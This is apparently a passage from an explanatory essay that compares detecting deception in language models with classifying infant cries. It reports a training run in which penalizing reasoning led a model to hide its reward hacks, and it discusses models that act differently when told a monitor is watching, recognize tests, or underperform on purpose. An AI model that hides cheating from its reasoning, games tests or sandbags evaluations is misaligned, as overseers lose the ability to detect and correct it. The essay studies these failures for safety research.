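Suppose the number of hacks also rose by 26%, from 100 to 126. The number the model didn't mention in its reasoning would then have risen from about 11 to about 46, while the number it did mention would have fallen only from 89 to 80.

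Google also looked at a comparable run in which the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning. In that run, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the beginning. This makes it much more likely that the change came from penalizing the reasoning, rather than from the model writing less about hacking as it became more practiced.

Google could discover all this because the solutions gave evidence that didn't depend on the reasoning. Someone reading a program can often see that it cheats, whatever the model wrote beforehand. But an intention to deceive may leave no evidence outside the reasoning. If training punished every written sign of that intention, the signs could disappear while the intention remained, and developers would have nothing to compare the reasoning with.

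A cry classifier's labels, even wrong ones, don't usually change how babies cry. But in RLHF, developers use a program's scores to train the model, which changes the answers it gives later. A measure that was valid before training may stop being valid because developers trained on it. They can reduce this risk by using some measures only for testing.

### Where the comparison with babies breaks down

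Models are easier to study than babies in several ways. For example, researchers can copy a model and rerun the same conversation with one detail changed, but they cannot rerun the moment a baby cried and change only whether the baby had just been fed.

The loan model would be a good subject. Researchers could give it the same application thousands of times, telling it in half the runs that a monitor will read the summary and in the other half that nobody will. If the critical language were equally common in both groups, a habit would better explain it. If the model instead mentioned nationality openly when told that nobody would read the summary, it would seem to be taking the monitor into account. The word "monitor" could still be triggering a learned habit, so the researchers should describe the monitor in several ways, including some that the model is unlikely to have seen in training.

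Researchers can also edit a model's internal activity, as Lindsey did, and read its training data. In the hidden-objective audit, only the team without this access failed. Brain recordings of newborns are much cruder than recordings of a model's activity, and researchers cannot briefly remove a baby's hunger to hear how the cry changes.

A thousand runs of one model can show very precisely how it behaves in a particular situation, but they provide little evidence about models with different training. Similarly, the many recordings from six babies with asphyxia provide little evidence about other babies with the condition. Developers also keep releasing new models, so a detector they validated on one may need to be validated again on the next.

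Unlike babies, models can recognize when they are being tested. Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon has a section on this evaluation awareness and on deliberate underperformance. If a model behaves well because it has recognized a test, its behavior is poor evidence of what it will do elsewhere. Awareness of being tested is also a hidden state, with the same labeling problem as deception. Researchers know which conversations are tests, but not which ones the model has recognized as tests. They can create this awareness by telling the model it is being tested, but a model that has been told may behave differently from one that became suspicious on its own.

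A model can also adapt to tests without any awareness. Sheshadri and colleagues released their planted model and its datasets so that other researchers could test auditing methods on them. However, descriptions of published tests can end up in the training text of later models. A later model might then do well on a test for reasons unrelated to its objectives, much as a cry classifier does well on clips that were in its training set.

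A more basic difference is that babies do get hungry, even if a particular cry gives no sign of it, whereas Smith and colleagues argue that there may sometimes be no fact about which belief or goal a language model has. A model might treat a claim as true in one conversation and false in the next, with nothing inside it that makes either one its real view. In those cases, a deception detector would have no correct answer to find, however many times researchers copied the model and however closely they inspected it. Researchers may be able to find out how often this happens by testing whether a model's apparent beliefs stay the same across many differently worded conversations and also predict what it does.
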